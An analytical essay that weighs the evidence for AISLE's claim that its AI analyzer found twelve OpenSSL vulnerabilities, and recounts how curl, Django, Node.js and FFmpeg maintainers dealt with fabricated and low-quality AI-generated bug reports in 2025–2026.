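AISLE says it sent reproduction steps, analyses of causes and proposed patches. The reproduction steps are probably the most valuable to a maintainer deciding whether a flaw exists, because a crash on the maintainer's own machine is hard to dismiss as an invention. OpenSSL hasn't published the reports, but outsiders can compare AISLE's description of them with the public patches.

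The patches support AISLE's analysis of the causes. Ustinov changed the same two calls that AISLE's article identifies as the source of the CMS flaw. Mráz added checks for the key length and the salt, the two settings that AISLE's other article identifies as the source of the flaw it describes. However, AISLE published both articles after OpenSSL had fixed the flaws, so it could have used the patches to improve its explanations.

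There is less evidence about the reproduction steps. Ustinov's test for the CMS flaw is dated 11 January, a day before his fix, so he seems to have had a malformed message before he corrected the code. He may have received it from AISLE or made it himself.

The proposed patches are the hardest part to check. For the PKCS#12 flaw, AISLE writes that its analyzer "recommended a fix that was accepted by the OpenSSL team". OpenSSL credits that fix to Mráz alone. The code AISLE prints is identical to his, including the comments, but he could have adopted AISLE's proposal, or AISLE could have copied the released version. AISLE's article on the CMS flaw doesn't include a proposed patch.

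In its PKCS#12 article, AISLE also advises users to upgrade to OpenSSL 3.4.1, 3.5.1 or 3.6.1, but the first two versions still have the flaw. It was fixed in 3.4.4 and 3.5.5. This error was in a public article, not a report to OpenSSL, so it doesn't show that the reports had similar errors.

### Was OpenSSL an easy target?

A commenter on Fort's post about the twelve flaws suspected that OpenSSL was a special case and thought its code was in poor condition. The commenter repeated a remark from Hacker News that none of the flaws applied to BoringSSL, the version of the library that Google split off in 2014. If flaws were unusually easy to find in OpenSSL, AISLE's twelve CVEs are less impressive.

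The remark about BoringSSL is correct. BoringSSL (2026) lists all twelve flaws in a table and marks each "not affected". It attributes eight of them to changes OpenSSL made after the split. Google had removed the code affected by the other four when it created BoringSSL.

The table lists more than one reason for some flaws, but Google had deleted the relevant code or the whole module for seven of the twelve, including the CMS and OCB flaws. BoringSSL avoided many of the flaws by having fewer features. This supports part of the objection, since OpenSSL maintains a lot of code that few people use and probably gets little scrutiny. But it doesn't show that Google would have written the same features more carefully.

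Two comparisons test that more directly, and BoringSSL did better in both. Both libraries can receive compressed certificates, but BoringSSL checks the length that OpenSSL failed to check. Both also have a data structure, ASN1_TYPE, that can hold several kinds of data, so code must check which kind it contains before using it. OpenSSL's failure to do so caused three of the Low flaws and the salt problem in PKCS#12 files. After the advisory, BoringSSL's developers searched their code for the same mistake and found none.

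Fort's main argument against the objection is that people had examined OpenSSL for decades without finding these flaws. He dates three of them to 1998–2000 and says that one of these, CVE-2026-22796, a missing type check in PKCS#7, came from SSLeay, OpenSSL's 1990s predecessor. He doesn't name the other two, but they are probably the flaws in the line-buffering filter and in PKCS#12 decryption, because OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists only those two and CVE-2026-22796 as affecting version 1.0.2, the oldest version still maintained.

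According to BoringSSL's table, OpenSSL introduced the PKCS#7 flaw after the two projects split in 2014, but Fort gives an earlier date. Neither source identifies the change that caused the flaw. OpenSSL lists it as present from the first 1.0.2 release, in January 2015, so BoringSSL's date can be right only if the flaw entered the code in the few months between the split and that release. Fort's earlier date seems more likely.

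Even so, the age of these flaws is weak evidence that they were difficult to find, because a flaw can survive for 25 years when nobody looks at the code. OpenSSL's own command-line programs typically use the line-buffering filter only on VMS, an old operating system. The PKCS#7 functions are a legacy interface that OpenSSL tells developers to replace with CMS.

Most of the twelve also can't be traced back that far. Five affect only the 3.x versions, which OpenSSL first released in 2021, including the High and Moderate flaws. The Moderate one arrived with version 3.4 in October 2024, less than a year before AISLE reported it. Long human neglect therefore can't explain why it went unnoticed, but it also hadn't survived decades of scrutiny.

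Another commenter asked why bad code would give AI an advantage over people. One answer was that bad code contains more mistakes of common kinds, which take a lot of reading but little deep understanding to find, and that AI doesn't get bored. The three flaws fit this explanation fairly well. Two were missing length checks and the third was a failure to advance a pair of pointers, all in code outside the library's main use. They are better evidence of AISLE's thoroughness than of an ability to find flaws too subtle for a human expert. The distinction mattered less to OpenSSL's maintainers, since an attacker could have read the same code just as patiently.

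## What OpenSSL's officials said, and how much weight it bears

AISLE's blog post on the January release includes short statements from both OpenSSL officials, 77 words in total. Mráz called independent research one of the most important sources of security for OpenSSL and open source in general. He noted that AISLE had disclosed all twelve issues, and said OpenSSL appreciated "the high quality of the reports and their constructive collaboration with us" while it fixed them. Caswell said that keeping widely used cryptography secure takes close coordination between maintainers and researchers, and that OpenSSL appreciated AISLE's "responsible disclosures and the quality of their engagement".

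### Where the statements appeared

AISLE published both statements on 27 January, in its blog post and in a post by Fort on the discussion forum LessWrong. Of the two, its press release included only Mráz's. It isn't clear which of the three texts came out first. AISLE's website dates the press release 26 January, but the release itself and its entry in GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases* are dated the 27th.

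OpenSSL doesn't seem to have published either statement. In its advisory, OpenSSL credits AISLE's staff but doesn't comment on how good their reports were. The only thanks to AISLE on OpenSSL's website seem to be on the OpenSSL Foundation's *Our Supporters* page, where the Foundation thanks AISLE for free access to the analyzer.

The statements are almost certainly genuine. AISLE published them under the names of two people it was working with, on a day when both had reason to read the coverage, and neither is known to have objected. Both later endorsed the analyzer in an AISLE customer story.

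Mráz's statement is worded slightly differently in the blog post and AISLE's press release, so someone must have edited at least one version. In the blog post, he praises "the reports" and the collaboration during "the remediation". In the press release, he praises "these reports" and the collaboration during "the remediation process", and his opening sentence is in a different order. Most of these differences are cosmetic, but "these reports" can only mean the reports about the twelve flaws, while "the reports" could include everything AISLE had sent, even reports that OpenSSL turned down. The narrower reading is safer because in both versions Mráz has just mentioned the twelve flaws.

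### What Mráz and Caswell praised

Only Mráz praised the reports themselves, but he and Caswell both praised AISLE's conduct. Caswell said it had disclosed the flaws responsibly, which presumably means it kept them private until the release, and had worked well with the maintainers afterwards.

Neither man mentioned AI, and the phrase "independent research" could also describe a person's work without it. Neither commented on how hard the flaws were to find or how dangerous they were. AISLE's blog post calls the release "an important milestone for autonomous security systems" and then introduces Mráz's statement with "As Tomáš Mráz", as if he were making the same point, though he said nothing about autonomous systems.

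Their silence about AI isn't evidence that they doubted AISLE's account. They could judge the e-mails and patches they received, but they hadn't watched AISLE find anything. OpenSSL also has no rule against naming an AI system. In a June 2026 advisory, OpenSSL (2026) credited a flaw to Thai Duong of Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Claude is Anthropic's AI model. The credits probably follow the reporter's wishes, and AISLE's staff may have asked for their own names. Still, these statements don't support AISLE's claim that AI found all twelve flaws.

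### Reasons to believe the praise

Mráz was in a good position to judge the reports. He wrote the fix for the Moderate flaw and signed both the advance notice and the advisory, and AISLE says he led the work on its reports. He didn't have to add praise to the plain credit in the advisory. Other OpenSSL developers had worked on the same flaws and would have noticed if he had praised poor reports.

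OpenSSL's actions also support his words. It accepted twelve flaws, gave each a CVE and credited AISLE's staff with five of the fixes. In *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, Fort argues that OpenSSL's maintainers are cautious and busy, and have good reason to reject any finding that isn't "absolutely clear cut". Fort is mostly right, because accepting a flaw means fixing it in as many as seven versions, warning distributors and publicly announcing that the software was unsafe, and a project has no reason to do all that for an invented problem.

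Fort exaggerates a little, because rejecting a real flaw is also risky. The reporter may publish it, or an attacker may find it. A careful project may therefore prefer to accept a real but minor flaw, and ten of the twelve were rated Low severity.

More importantly, the twelve CVEs show that the flaws were real, not that the reports were clear or saved the maintainers work. OpenSSL would have given the High flaw a CVE even if AISLE had described it in three confused lines. The main evidence of the reports' quality is Mráz's praise, which gives outsiders information that the advisory doesn't. The fixes that OpenSSL took from AISLE, most of them only a few lines long, are weaker evidence.

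### Reasons for caution

The statements come from a vendor's publicity. AISLE chose which remarks to print and where, and presumably asked for them. A maintainer asked for a comment is unlikely to call the reports mediocre. Thanking people who report flaws privately is customary and sensible, since they may find more and could publish them without warning. AISLE returned the compliments in the same blog post, calling the OpenSSL team's responsiveness "exceptional" and thanking Mráz, Caswell and Horman by name.

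OpenSSL also came to benefit from the relationship. According to Fort, OpenSSL listed AISLE as an in-kind supporter by mid-February. AISLE says the Foundation adopted the analyzer after the January release. Neither side has said whether they were already discussing the adoption when Mráz and Caswell gave their statements.

The praise for AISLE seems not to have been routine, because OpenSSL doesn't appear to have used similar terms to thank other people who reported flaws. In its advisories it treats them all alike. Hamza of Metadust, who independently found the Moderate flaw, got one sentence in the January advisory, and Lübbe got one in OpenSSL's February correction.

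OpenSSL does praise outsiders on its own website. In May 2025, OpenSSL (2025) launched its Distinguished Contributor Awards for people who write code. It honoured four whose work had brought post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers, into version 3.5. An outside audit is a closer comparison to AISLE's work. OpenSSL (2016) discussed that audit in a post that set out the auditors' recommendations and what it had already done about them. The audit found no flaw rated Moderate or higher in any released version. AISLE found a High flaw and a Moderate one, but OpenSSL doesn't seem to have written a similar post about AISLE's work.

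The statements were warmer than OpenSSL's usual credits, but that may reflect AISLE's need for a press release quotation more than the quality of its reports. Most people who report a flaw don't issue a press release, so they don't need a quotation. If Hamza had asked for one, Mráz might well have given it.

### How many reports OpenSSL rejected

Neither AISLE nor OpenSSL has published how many of AISLE's reports OpenSSL rejected, which is the most useful figure that is missing. OpenSSL's public list of vulnerabilities contains only those it accepted, and a report it rejects after a private e-mail leaves no public record.

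By the end of January, AISLE had 15 CVEs in OpenSSL, including the three from the autumn. AISLE counts six more findings that never got a CVE because OpenSSL fixed the code before releasing it. Fort describes only four of these on LessWrong, including two memory errors and a command that didn't always set proper permissions on private key files. If AISLE's count of six is right, OpenSSL acted on 21 findings.

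If AISLE sent 25 reports to get those 21 results, it was an exceptionally good source for OpenSSL's maintainers. The same 15 CVEs would be much less impressive if it sent 200, because the maintainers would have had to read about nine useless reports for every useful one.

Mráz's statement is some evidence on this point, since he was in a position to know the number. He would be unlikely to praise AISLE's reports so warmly after reviewing 180 bad ones. But his statement is too general to show whether there were 25 reports or 40, and if he meant only the twelve that led to CVEs, it isn't evidence about the rejected ones.

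### AISLE's claim of a false-positive rate below 5%

In a conference talk, *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, Krivka and Vlcek (2026) put the false-positive rate of AISLE's system below 5%. According to a summary of the talk, this rate applied to the system's work on open-source software in general, not just OpenSSL, over six months in which it found and verified more than 500 vulnerabilities. In June, AISLE (2026) used the same figure to advertise Snapshot, a product that scans a customer's code on the customer's own computers.

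AISLE seems to use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of findings that turn out to be wrong. It uses the term that way in *SAST, rebuilt from scratch with AI*, a sales page that compares its analyzer with older code scanners. The page puts the industry average at about 90% and explains that engineers investigate nine worthless findings for every real one.

On that definition, a rate of 5% would mean that OpenSSL received about one false report alongside the 21 good findings. But AISLE doesn't give a separate rate for OpenSSL, and an average over many projects can hide a much worse result in one of them. Its figures also differ. AISLE claims a rate below 10% on its sales page, and by November 2026 it was claiming on its home page, *AI That Secures the World's Critical Software*, that 91% of findings were true, which leaves 9% false. The product may have changed, or AISLE may have measured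 different things, but it hasn't explained how it arrived at any of these numbers. The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* (2026) listed the 5% among the figures for which AISLE is the only source.

Even if the 5% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many reports OpenSSL rejected, because a finding can be correct and still not count as a vulnerability under OpenSSL's policy. The 500 vulnerabilities in the talk led to 133 CVEs, about a quarter as many. Part of the gap exists because some projects don't issue CVEs, but maintainers of other projects may have agreed that there was a bug without agreeing that it mattered for security.

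Fort makes a more modest claim about AISLE's reports to curl. He writes that, in addition to its first reports, AISLE privately sent curl's maintainers more than 30 issues, and that "the majority" were valid security issues. A majority could mean 95%, but people usually state a figure that high. Some of the rest may have been real bugs with no bearing on security. AISLE could count those as true positives, but curl's maintainers would still have had to triage them.

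### How others took the news

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, commented on LinkedIn on the day of the release. In the version that Fort quotes, he was "a little amazed" by the number of CVEs and recommended the release to anyone curious about "what AI can do for Open Source security when used for good". Unlike OpenSSL's officials, he gave AI the credit. He hadn't handled the OpenSSL reports, but he had received AISLE's reports on curl. He had also just ended curl's bug bounty because of the poor quality of other people's reports. His comment is therefore better evidence about AISLE in general than about its work on OpenSSL. AISLE later put the comment next to Mráz's statement on its sales page, under the heading "Proof".

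Most of the press coverage relied on AISLE. Infosecurity Magazine printed both officials' statements as worded in AISLE's blog post. TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem* put Mráz's praise in its headline and attached it to an "AI-assisted" team, though he had kept his praise separate from the use of AI. heise online, also citing the blog post, found the use of AI noteworthy. Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* went further and concluded that the discovery revealed "how problematic manual human vulnerability detection can be". Neither Mráz nor Caswell had said anything like that. Repetition by several outlets doesn't make the statements better supported, since all the coverage goes back to one company's announcement.

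The contrast with curl also came from AISLE. On LessWrong, Fort argued that AI was making the typical report worse and the best ones better. Infosecurity Magazine didn't mention curl, and TechRadar's headline drew a looser contrast with other jobs where AI is less welcome. Fort's comparison has some merit, but it compares AISLE's reports to OpenSSL, which its staff had checked, with whatever strangers sent to curl in the hope of a reward.

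The best-known endorsement came three weeks later from Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he cited the title of Fort's article, *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, and added "and I agree". He quoted three paragraphs of the article and closed with two sentences of his own, saying that AI was changing cybersecurity faster than expected and that both attackers and defenders would use it. He did not indicate that he had examined the reports or spoken to OpenSSL.

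One of his readers asked how anyone could know that Google's experts had missed these flaws, since they might have found them and kept quiet. There is no evidence that they did, though nobody can rule it out. Another reader argued that the flaws left behind matter more than the ones found, because an attacker needs only one. Fort had conceded part of this in January, when he wrote that AISLE couldn't say how much safer it had made OpenSSL because nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the library contained.

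By November, AISLE's home page had a testimonial under Schneier's name, stating that AISLE had found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs from 2025 and calling this "historically unusual". Fort wrote those words and Schneier had only quoted them, so AISLE was presenting its own praise of itself as Schneier's. This is a good reason to trace any endorsement on AISLE's website back to its source. Mráz's and Caswell's statements can also be traced only as far as AISLE, but the company attributed the statements to them from the first day.

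## Maintainers' complaints about AI-generated reports in 2025

The curl project documented its trouble with AI slop unusually well. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, published figures and many of the bad reports. Since 2019, curl had run its bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies and open-source projects.

### What the reports cost curl

In July 2025, curl's security team had seven members. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that each report took three or four of them perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes as long as three hours, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he noted that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, so one bad report could take all the time a colleague had for curl that week. He counted eight in the week before he wrote.

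Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the reports curl had received so far in 2025 were AI slop. About 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. curl was receiving about two reports a week, or roughly 54 by early July. On those figures, about 11 were slop, three were vulnerabilities, and some 40 were neither. Some of these 40 were probably ordinary bugs. Others were what Stenberg called "human slop", equally worthless reports that he couldn't immediately attribute to AI.

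The share of real vulnerabilities had once been about three times as high. Stenberg (2024) wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that by January 2024 curl had received 415 reports through the bounty and confirmed 64 of them, or 15%. Two thirds described neither a vulnerability nor any other bug. Worthless reports were therefore not new, but Stenberg wrote that the earlier ones had been quick to spot and had rarely wasted much time.

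The number of reports in early 2025 wasn't much higher than before, since 415 in under five years already comes to between one and two a week. curl's problem then was mainly that the reports had become worse and harder to dismiss. The number rose sharply later in the year. Stenberg (2026) recalled in *High-Quality Chaos* that, over 2025 as a whole, curl received reports at more than double the rate of earlier years. It received twenty in the first 16 days of 2026.

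The 20% figure is rough. Around April 2025, Stenberg had marked only 11 of the bounty's first 520 reports as slop, though most of the 520 dated from before the problem began. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, slides for a February 2026 talk, Stenberg (2026) put the share at 30–70% and admitted that the exact rate was hard to assess. This is partly because people make the same mistakes without AI. For example, the slides list "arbitrary file read via file://" as human stupidity, because file:// addresses are meant for reading local files, but curl's public list of AI slop includes a report with almost the same complaint.

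The 5% figure is more reliable, because curl's security team decides which reports describe real vulnerabilities and doesn't have to guess whether someone used AI to write them. But it is based on about three cases in half a year.

### An invented flaw in HTTP/3

On 4 May 2025, the HackerOne user evilginx sent curl a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, which Stenberg later used as his standard example of slop. HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, carries several streams of data over one connection. evilginx (2025) claimed that a malicious server could make two of these streams depend on each other in a loop, causing curl to corrupt its own memory and crash, or possibly run the attacker's code.

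The report seemed to contain everything a maintainer could want, including code for the malicious server, a script to start the attack, and output from GDB, a debugger used to examine crashes. The output placed the crash in a function whose name starts with "ngtcp2", the name of a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3. It also showed a processor register filled with the code for the letter A. This was consistent with the server code, which sent long runs of A, as security researchers often do because they are easy to recognise in memory.

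Stenberg states in his slides that the function doesn't exist, the crash doesn't happen, and the debugger session and register contents are made up. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of the talk for the news site LWN, quotes him as saying he "wasted far too much time" on the report.

Some details of the report were suspicious. To run the attack, curl's developers would first have had to apply a patch to another project's server software. The patch had a blank author line and the identifiers 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, which look like placeholders because git's real identifiers follow no such pattern. But a careless person reporting a real flaw could also have left out a name, so neither the identifiers nor the blank line would have justified closing the report unread.

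Each of the reporter's answers gave the curl project more to check. Harry Sintonen, a security researcher who publicly criticised the report, wrote that when someone challenged the missing functions, the reporter pointed to older or newer versions of the software and cited changes that didn't exist either.

The reporter eventually withdrew the report, but curl published it anyway. Gooding (2025), in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports*, a post for the security company Socket, explains that withdrawing a report can protect a user's reputation score on HackerOne. HackerOne lowers the score when a project closes a report as "not applicable", but not when the user closes it.

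### Why a false report takes longer to refute than to write

Someone can ask a chatbot to find a security flaw in curl and make it sound horrible, then send the result within minutes. The maintainer has to show that the flaw doesn't exist. A real flaw is easy to accept once the maintainer sees the crash. But if nothing crashes, the flaw may still be real, because the maintainer may have the wrong version, settings or processor. AISLE's OCB finding in OpenSSL, for example, was real but appeared only on certain processors.

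Stenberg described one such case in a January 2024 post. On the morning of 28 December 2023, a user reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was in good English, came from an account with a decent reputation and included a proposed fix. Stenberg thought it looked better than the average first report. Within nineteen minutes he had read the code three times without finding the overflow, so he asked where it was. After several more questions and invented answers, he closed the report that afternoon.

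He contrasted it with an earlier report whose sender claimed that the fix for an unpublished curl flaw had leaked. The sender mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and Stenberg could dismiss the claim quickly. He concluded that bad reports are worse for a project when they look more credible, because they take longer to dismiss.

AISLE sent OpenSSL reproduction steps, analyses and patches, but the two false reports to curl had much the same parts. The test of a report is therefore whether its steps work when the maintainer follows them, since a bad report can also include a patch and a tidy explanation.

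A possible vulnerability takes priority over almost everything else in a project, so developers also have to stop fixing ordinary bugs to look at false reports. Stenberg's slides add the effects on maintainers' sleep and mental health, and the danger that a tired team rejects a real report. Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025), the write-up of an interview with him, compares the pattern to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker disables a server by sending it more requests than it can answer. The effect is similar, though many of the people sending reports meant no harm.

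By about January 2026, the reports had changed again. Stenberg found fewer of them idiotic, but almost everyone now wrote with AI, which made the reports too long. Each follow-up question produced "another minor essay" with bullet points and references to several specifications, so even a reporter with a genuine bug could waste the curl team's time.

### The bounty as an incentive

curl's bounty paid $500 for a flaw of low severity and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Brockmeier reports Stenberg's view that people were sending slop for the money, and that this was also why they labelled every report critical. When a report costs nothing to write, even a tiny chance of payment makes it worth sending. If a project mistakenly paid $500 for one false report in a hundred, each would earn its sender $5 on average for a few minutes' work.

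Some projects may have paid for false reports. Sintonen pointed to bounties from other organisations on evilginx's public HackerOne record, and argued that for a company without the right expert, paying is cheaper than investigating. This is plausible, but the payments don't show that the reports were false, and Sintonen wrote only that this "seems" to have happened.

Money explains only part of the problem. Stenberg thought that many reporters sincerely believed they were helping, because advertising had convinced them that AI could find vulnerabilities. At his February talk, an audience member described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never paid a bounty. Stenberg had written in July that dropping the reward might not stop the reports and could also drive away some skilled researchers.

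### How curl responded

In May 2025, two days after the HTTP/3 report, curl began asking everyone who reported a flaw whether they had used AI. Anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions to check that a person understood the report. curl also began immediately banning people who sent slop. In the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Stenberg wrote that curl still hadn't seen "a single valid security report done with AI help".

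Neither measure worked for long. Brockmeier writes that three or four reporters answered the question honestly before people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open a new account the next day.

Stenberg also tried to embarrass people who sent such reports by keeping a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which grew from 21 reports in mid-July to 36 by 23 November. He thought it helped a little. In January 2026, during a long discussion, someone whose report he had mocked accused him of ruining their professional life. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, considered that an exaggeration, since he knew only an alias, but conceded that such a person might be a teenager who had made one mistake. He still defended ridicule as a way of teaching people never to report a flaw unless they understand it and can reproduce it.

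Another idea was to charge reporters a fee and refund it for good reports. Stenberg rejected this in July as hostile to outsiders and hard to administer. It came up again in December, when a user called bluca replied to a chart of the year's reports that Stenberg (2025) had posted. bluca said that things were similar on YesWeHack, a rival platform, and that platforms might have to start taking deposits.

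By December 2025, some AI-assisted reports had become useful, and Stenberg's remark from May was out of date. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, counted six reports that week. Two were clearly slop and one was a real vulnerability, the third that curl planned to publish in January. People had found all three vulnerabilities with AI-powered tools. curl was also working with AISLE by this time, and Stenberg distinguished tools like AISLE's from the slop.

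On 26 January 2026, Stenberg announced that the bounty would close at the end of the month. By July 2025 the programme had led to 81 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $90,000, and Stenberg had long considered it a success. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the rewards had created "too strong incentives" to look for or invent problems in bad faith. curl also refused to help anyone claim a reward from another source for flaws in curl.

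AI slop was the main public reason for ending curl's bug bounty, but it wasn't the only source of work for the team. Earlier that month, curl had received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability, and the team needed "a good while" to deal with them. Stenberg wrote that the aim of ending the bounty was to stop people from sending badly researched reports, "AI generated or not".

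The effect of ending the bounty is unclear. In early February, Stenberg thought it might not make much difference. By April he no longer considered slop a problem, but in the meantime AI tools had improved, and curl had left HackerOne and returned.

### Python, Django and Node.js

The complaint began before 2025 and extended beyond curl. Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation and helps triage reports for several Python projects, warned about such reports in December 2024. Gooding quotes him as saying that they look potentially legitimate at first glance "and thus require time to refute". Stenberg had made the same observation about curl eleven months earlier. One of Larson's examples involved a scanning tool and may not have involved a chatbot. Someone reported that urllib3, a Python library for web requests, used the insecure protocol SSLv2. The tool had found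 the protocol's name in code that switched it off, and the person hadn't checked what the code did.

Django, a framework for building websites in Python, had added rules for AI-assisted reports to its security policy by 11 July 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted them. According to the policy, Django's security team was receiving more and more reports written partly or wholly with AI, many of them inaccurate or fictitious. Reporters may use AI, but they must name the tools and what they used them for, check that the flaw is real and reproducible, and leave out invented code. Django closes reports without a reply if they look like unchecked AI output, and may ban people who keep sending them.

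The refusal to reply is probably the most useful part. It saves the maintainers from the exchanges that took up so much of curl's time, in which each question brings another invented answer. But an honest reporter who writes badly, or who uses AI to translate, may never learn why the report failed. Stenberg worried about such people in 2024 and argued that signs of AI in the wording weren't enough to dismiss a report.

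Node.js restricted who could send vulnerability reports after receiving more than 30 between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, which was more than its security team could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) announced that reporters with a track record on HackerOne needed a score of at least 1.0 for the quality of their past reports. Newcomers without a score could still send a few reports until February, when Node.js told them to contact the team through a chat channel instead. Node.js complained of "low-quality reports" in the notice but didn't mention AI, so the notice is only indirect evidence about AI-generated reports.

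Rules based on reputation take little effort to apply because nobody has to read the report first, but they also shut out capable newcomers. Benjamin Piouffle of Open Collective, which runs a funding platform for community projects, told Gooding that its inbox was "flooded with AI garbage". He was considering accepting reports only from verified researchers, but feared that this would make it harder for beginners to enter the profession. AISLE was also a newcomer when it first wrote to OpenSSL, but its lack of a reputation was no obstacle because OpenSSL accepts reports by e-mail from anyone.

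Bounty platforms, which earn their money by bringing in reports, faced the same problem. Bugcrowd, one of HackerOne's competitors, describes submissions that make speculative claims about the damage and include hardly any reproduction steps. It believes that a small but growing share comes from automated systems that send out template reports in bulk, and banning one person at a time does little to stop such systems.

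### Real flaws without fixes

Some maintainers objected to correct reports. The best-known dispute of 2025 was between Google and FFmpeg, an open-source project whose video and audio software is part of many other products. Volunteers do much of the work on it. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, had reported a memory error in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from the 1995 computer game Rebel Assault II. FFmpeg's developers fixed the error, but in the autumn they complained publicly that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find flaws in people's hobby code and expecting volunteers to fix them. They wanted Google to send patches or money, and called such findings "CVE slop".

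That phrase obscures the fact that the FFmpeg flaw was real, unlike the HTTP/3 flaw reported in curl. Hardly anyone needs to play videos from that game, but the FFmpeg flaw was more dangerous than that suggests. FFmpeg can recognise a file's format by itself, so an attacker could send such a file to a program that expects ordinary video. The High-severity flaw in OpenSSL's CMS code was similar in this respect.

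In July 2025, Google's security team Project Zero announced a disclosure policy that also covered Big Sleep. Within a week of reporting a flaw, Google would publish the product's name and the date of the report, but no technical details. Those would normally follow after 90 days, even if there was no fix. Google argued that early notice would help companies that build on other people's software prepare for the fix and pass it on sooner. Deadlines also protect users from suppliers that would otherwise do nothing. But a deadline meant to pressure large companies puts the same pressure on a few volunteers, and attackers can use the product's name to decide where to look.

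FFmpeg's case is strongest on who should pay for the fix. Google uses FFmpeg, can afford engineers to fix it, and chose to look for the flaw. The counterargument is that the flaw endangered users whether or not Google reported it, and that knowing about it is useful even without a patch. Both arguments can be true, and they leave open how much someone who finds a flaw owes the project.

It is also unclear how much work a patch saves. At the February talk, Stenberg said that the patches AI tools proposed were "never good" and that people fixed code much better. Later that year, in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) complained that reports "rarely contain fixes", but he also noted that the curl team needed hours to days to assess each report and that the fix was usually quick once they had confirmed the flaw. A patch would therefore save curl the smaller part of the work.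 It could save FFmpeg much more, because a fix there may require someone who still understands a thirty-year-old game format.

### What maintainers objected to

The complaints amount to seven objections. A reporter can avoid some of them and still run into the others.

1. **The flaw doesn't exist.** The reporter, or the reporter's chatbot, has invented functions, crashes or debugger output, as in curl's HTTP/3 case.
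2. **Nobody checked the report before sending it.** The reporter can't reproduce the flaw or explain it. Both curl and Django made this their central demand.
3. **The problem is real but isn't a vulnerability,** or is much less serious than the reporter claims. curl's seven reports in sixteen hours included several ordinary bugs.
4. **The report is too long,** and an AI also writes the answers to the maintainers' questions.
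5. **The reporter hides the use of AI.** curl and Django both asked people to disclose it, and curl found that they soon stopped doing so.
6. **There are too many reports for the team to handle.** This was Node.js's reason for its new rule, and it can apply even if every report is good.
7. **A finder with plenty of money sends a real flaw without a fix or funding,** and leaves the repair to volunteers. This was FFmpeg's complaint about Google.

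## AISLE's reports to curl, the project that had complained most

From September 2025, curl's security team received AISLE's reports alongside low-quality AI-generated reports from strangers. The same people judged both in the same months, so this is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two. The comparison is imperfect because the team knew who had sent each report, and because AISLE delivered many of its findings in private lists, while strangers sent theirs one at a time through HackerOne.

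### The "new breed" of analyzers

Google's Big Sleep team sent curl a real flaw found with AI on 11 August 2025, before AISLE had done so. In mid-September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers reported a genuine mistake and then sent over 200 possible ones, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI-powered code analyzer. Fort reported AISLE's first confirmed flaw on 23 September. curl was then getting three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025).

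On 10 October, Stenberg described the new tools in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025). curl's developers already ran several conventional analyzers and fixed everything these flagged, so the number of new findings surprised him. Most were small mistakes, such as mixed-up variables, misread return codes and minor memory leaks, and "remarkably few" were complete false positives. He thought the AI tools found mistakes that conventional analyzers had missed mainly because a conventional analyzer needs a working build of the program, and developers can build curl with too many combinations of operating systems and libraries to check each one. The AI tools read all the code without building it, including parts that hardly any other tool had examined.

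In its customer story about curl, AISLE quotes Stenberg's phrase "a new breed of analyzer" and illustrates it with its own findings. Stenberg did include AISLE in the new breed, but most of what had impressed him came from Rogers and ZeroPath. Rogers and Fort had together sent more than 400 possible issues by then, and only about twenty were Fort's.

A week later, curl's maintainers had worked through all 809 issues from the two tools. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 17 October 2025 that about 15% were real problems that they fixed, which makes roughly 120 fixes. He gave no separate rate for AISLE, and ZeroPath had supplied over 600 of the issues.

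Stenberg was pleased with the reports even though curl rejected 85% of them. Rogers and Fort had presented their 809 findings as lists of possible problems, not as critical vulnerabilities. Many of the issues that curl rejected from Rogers's first list were accurate but too minor to fix, and Stenberg found that even the ones he dismissed "often have some insights". He and a colleague got through that list in a couple of days.

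### Eleven CVEs by June 2026

By the end of January 2026, AISLE had five CVEs in curl, including three of the six that curl 8.18.0 fixed that month. One of the three affected users who tell curl to accept only a particular public key from a server, because curl skipped that check when it used HTTP/3 with the GnuTLS library. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, credits Fort with finding it.

AISLE also counts 24 pull requests from this period, for a total of "29 valid findings". Fort makes a stronger claim, that a majority of AISLE's 30 or more private reports were valid security issues. This can hardly be right by curl's standard, because curl had given AISLE only five CVEs in total. Fort was probably including bugs with some bearing on security that curl fixed without a CVE.

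The ordinary bug fixes were still a substantial contribution. In May 2026, Stenberg estimated in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He named AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security as the main tools, but did not say how many fixes each had led to.

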